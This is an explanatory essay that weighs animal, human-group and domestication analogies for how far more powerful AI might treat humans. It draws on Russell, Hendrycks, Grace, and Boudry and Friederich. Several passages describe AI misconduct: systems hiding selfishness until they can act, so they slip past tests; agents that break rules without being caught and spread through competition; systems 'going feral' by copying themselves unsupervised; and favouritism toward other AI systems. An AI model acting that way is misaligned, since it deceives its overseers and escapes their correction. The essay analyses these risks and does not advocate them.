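A comparison is useful for prediction only if the two cases share the features that produced the outcome. Whether the stronger side has a selfish reason for restraint depends on the size of the power gap, whether the two sides can communicate and trade, and whether the stronger side needs anything from the weaker one. If it has no such reason, the outcome depends on whether it cares about the weaker side anyway, so we also need to know where its values came from and whether the weaker side helped to shape them.

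### The gorilla problem

The best-known version of the animal comparison comes from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls it the gorilla problem. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Russell writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage around ten million years ago. Humans are weaker than gorillas but more intelligent, and whether gorillas survive now depends on what people do. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich describe the worry that our fate could come to depend on the goodwill of AI in the same way.

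The case of gorillas is a good reason to think that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one without anybody planning it. It is a weaker guide to what happens afterwards, because people have destroyed gorillas' forests but have also died protecting gorillas. The ancestors of gorillas also had no say in what humans would want. They produced the human lineage by pure chance, whereas people are building AI on purpose (Taipei Times, 2024).

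### Hendrycks on selection and selfishness

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that the intentions of AI's builders may eventually matter little. In Boudry and Friederich's account of his argument, AI development already meets the three conditions for natural selection: AI systems differ from one another, companies copy some and drop others, and new systems inherit features from old ones. Selection usually produces selfish creatures, and Hendrycks does not expect kinship or reciprocity to prevent selfishness between humans and AI systems that surpass them at everything.

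He uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever its intentions. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The second agent will sometimes do better, so companies will adopt it to keep up with their rivals. They will also let it make more decisions and check its work less often, because checking is slow. Careful developers can't stop this by themselves, since less careful ones will outcompete them.

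Even a small advantage in earnings could let less scrupulous AI agents spread quickly. Suppose they earn 2% more than other agents, and companies copy each kind every day in proportion to its earnings. The less scrupulous kind would grow from 1% of all agents to half in about 232 days. If the copying happened once per human generation of 25 years instead, the same change would take about 5,800 years.

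This argument doesn't assume that AI systems would dislike people. Most of what humans do to animals also comes from use and indifference rather than dislike, which is why Hendrycks's argument and the gorilla problem complement each other.

### Trading with ants

People who hope that powerful AI would trade with humans often hear that humans don't trade with ants. In a post called "We don't trade with ants", Katja Grace (2023) argues that ants could do useful work that people can't get from them by force, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, keeping pests off crops or looking for leaks behind walls. She therefore thinks the reasoning behind the reply is broadly wrong. That reasoning seems to be that ants have nothing people want, and that people could take it if they did. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that they could keep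 the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 a day, which is probably less than a human cleaner would charge.

The deal fails because people can't explain it to ants, and ants may not have the memory to keep a promise. The comparison doesn't fit AI systems, because they can talk to humans and so don't face the communication barrier that prevents trade with ants.

People sometimes trade with wild animals when they can communicate with them. Honey-hunters in Mozambique use a special call to attract the greater honeyguide, a bird that leads them to bees' nests and eats the wax they leave behind. In 2016 Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues reported that using this call instead of other sounds raised the chance of finding a nest from about 16% to 54%.

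Grace's argument is strongest while humans can still do things that AI systems can't. Grace accepts that this may not last, and that humans may eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. A creature with no skills could still offer to get out of the way, but that offer is worth only as much as the trouble it saves. If clearing ants from a house costs $10, talking ants could charge up to $10 worth of honey to leave, and they would have to accept less if pest control became cheaper.

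Humans also live on land and energy that an AI system might want for something else. Suppose the resources that support one person would be worth 10 units a day to the system, while that person's work is worth 4. Trade then gives the system no reason to leave the person those resources. Horses were in a similar position. They understood commands well enough to do valuable work, but after tractors and trucks replaced them, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

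Grace has shown that the usual ant comparison is a bad one. But being able to talk is limited protection, since the Moriori could talk to the people who conquered them.

### AI as a domesticated species

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI development meets the minimum conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and in many breeds they have favoured gentle and obedient ones. A dog that attacks people is likely to die without offspring. This selection has produced animals that are the opposite of selfish. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks's conclusion follows only if selection is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent chooses which traits to favour.

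Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, small random changes accumulate, and offspring inherit their features only from their parents. AI development is less Darwinian because developers know something about what their changes will do, sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and copy ideas from competitors. They also decide which systems to release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed to survive. Boudry and Friederich therefore regard AI as domesticated for as long as people control its reproduction.

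Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might want AI systems that are good at killing. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that it would be very dangerous for systems to "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power. They add that highly intelligent systems might direct their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection, but that would help humans only if the systems already wanted to.

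### Whether competition between developers brings blind selection back

Companies in a race may build systems that none of them would have chosen. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial and national competition. Regulators set strict standards, and airlines that neglect safety can lose their passengers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

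Competition helps make planes safe because crashes harm the customers and everyone hears about them. It does much less to remove harms that customers can't see or that fall on other people. The breeders of meat chickens control reproduction completely, yet they produced lame birds, which nobody wanted. An AI company could likewise select deliberately for most traits but miss one, such as honesty, and that might be enough to cause serious harm.

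Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has too many uses for anyone to list all the ways it might fail, and engineers don't understand its inner workings well. But they point out that breeders succeeded without knowing about DNA. Breeders could watch how a dog behaved, however, and the dog didn't know what they were looking for. A capable AI system might know, and could hide its selfishness until it was able to act on it.

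Boudry and Friederich answer that this story assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They have seen no good reason to expect that the systems would become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers ever managing to reverse the trend, which would have to happen for selection to be responsible.

A simple example supports part of this answer. Suppose accidents of training leave 100 of 1,000 candidate systems openly selfish and another 10 secretly selfish. Each round of tests catches 90% of the openly selfish systems and 10% of the secretly selfish ones. After two rounds, about one openly selfish system and eight secretly selfish ones are left. Testing has removed more than 90% of the selfish systems, so it has not bred selfishness. But nearly all the selfish systems that remain are good at passing tests, and a company might make a million copies of one of them.

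If hidden selfishness made a system more profitable, competition would favour it without developers knowing they were selecting for it. This seems the most likely way for something close to blind selection to return while people still control which systems get copied. That control also means less as AI systems do more of the designing and testing of their successors.

### What models learn from human writing

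Millidge had a different reason for hope: language models absorb human values from text before they compete with anyone. AI systems learn from billions of pages by and about people, which makes their case different from that of humans, who learned nothing from gorillas about how to treat them.

Human values have given most farmed animals little protection, so an AI system with exactly those values might treat us as we treat weaker species. Whether it would depends on how it interpreted those values. Most people put humans first, which for a human writer is the same as putting one's own kind first. From the same sentences, a model could learn to put humans first, which would protect us however powerful it became, or to put its own kind first, which would lead it to favour other AI systems.

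Developers also train models to help people, which should push the models toward the first reading. But some models have already shown a preference for text written by AI, so the second reading may influence them too.

The arguments people use to justify their treatment of animals could carry over as well. In *The Moral Status of Animals*, Nussbaum (2006) partly blames this treatment on the Stoics, who thought that animals had no intelligence and that people therefore had no duties to them. An AI system might draw the same conclusion about beings much less intelligent than itself. Kant thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals only because it makes people crueller to one another. His principle would still protect humans, since it covers all rational beings, however slowly they reason. Bentham's view that suffering is what counts would protect both humans and animals. Models are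 trained on the work of all these philosophers, but also on many texts that treat animals as food.

People's sympathy for animals has been inconsistent. In 55 BC the Roman leader Pompey staged a fight between men and elephants. When the elephants saw that they could not escape, they seemed to beg the crowd for mercy, and the spectators rose and cursed Pompey. In 2000 the High Court of Kerala, in India, found that circus animals in cramped cages were "beings entitled to dignified existence". Nussbaum treats such sympathy as a necessary guide but warns that people's interest in using animals easily corrupts it.

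Older language models seem to have picked up this inconsistency. In 2022 Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues, including Peter Singer, reported that AI systems reproduced common prejudices against farmed animals. Companies now put much more effort into teaching models how to behave, so newer ones may differ.

### The comparisons side by side

The last column of the table describes the situation people are trying to predict. The breeding comparison differs from the others because AI takes the place of the animal and humans are still the stronger side.

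| Feature | Humans and animals | Strong and weak human groups | Breeders and domestic animals | Future AI and humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power gap | Very large | Slight to very large | Very large | Possibly very large |
| Communication and trade | Very little | Full | Commands, but no bargaining | Full |
| Does the stronger side need the weaker? | Only some species | Often, for labour or as allies | Yes, for food, work or company | At first, but perhaps not later |
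| Source of the stronger side's values | Evolution and culture | Evolution and culture | Evolution and culture | Human writing, training and competition |
| Did the weaker side shape the stronger? | Hardly | Somewhat, by persuasion | Hardly, since breeders shaped the animals | Yes, by designing and training it |

If the animal comparison is right, humans will suffer most where they are in the way or where AI systems have a use for them, and malice will have little to do with it. A few humans might do very well, as many pet dogs have. If AI systems neither need humans nor have anything to fear from them, the treatment of animals is a better comparison than dealings between human equals, because equals had selfish reasons to behave well and these AI systems would not. But we can't learn from the treatment of animals what AI systems will want.

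The history of relations between unequal human groups suggests a wider range of outcomes. It includes centuries of slavery, but also abolition, which the slaves' allies in the more powerful group helped to bring about. Humans might find allies among AI systems, as Hume thought women did among men. But humans would have to find these allies quickly, because the campaign against the British slave trade took decades and a gap in power between humans and AI could open much faster.

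If AI is like a domestic animal, it will mostly do what developers select for, with some unpleasant surprises, as long as developers control which systems get copied. This comparison fits the present better than the future Russell worries about, in which AI becomes more powerful than its developers. No breed of dog has become more powerful than its breeders, so we don't know whether an obedient breed would stay obedient if it did.

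The stronger side is human in all three comparisons, so they are poor evidence about how a very different kind of mind would use power. An AI system could also copy itself exactly or rewrite its own values, which no human group has been able to do.

None of the three includes a weaker side that designed the stronger one. Ageing parents may come closest, because they bring up children who become stronger than they are. Nussbaum cites a 1998 estimate that nearly one in four American households was caring for a relative or friend over fifty, and many of those people could presumably never return the help. But parents do not have to create a child's capacity for affection, which evolved long before they were born. AI developers cannot assume that an AI already has a similar capacity, and they may have only a limited time to create one while they can still correct their mistakes.
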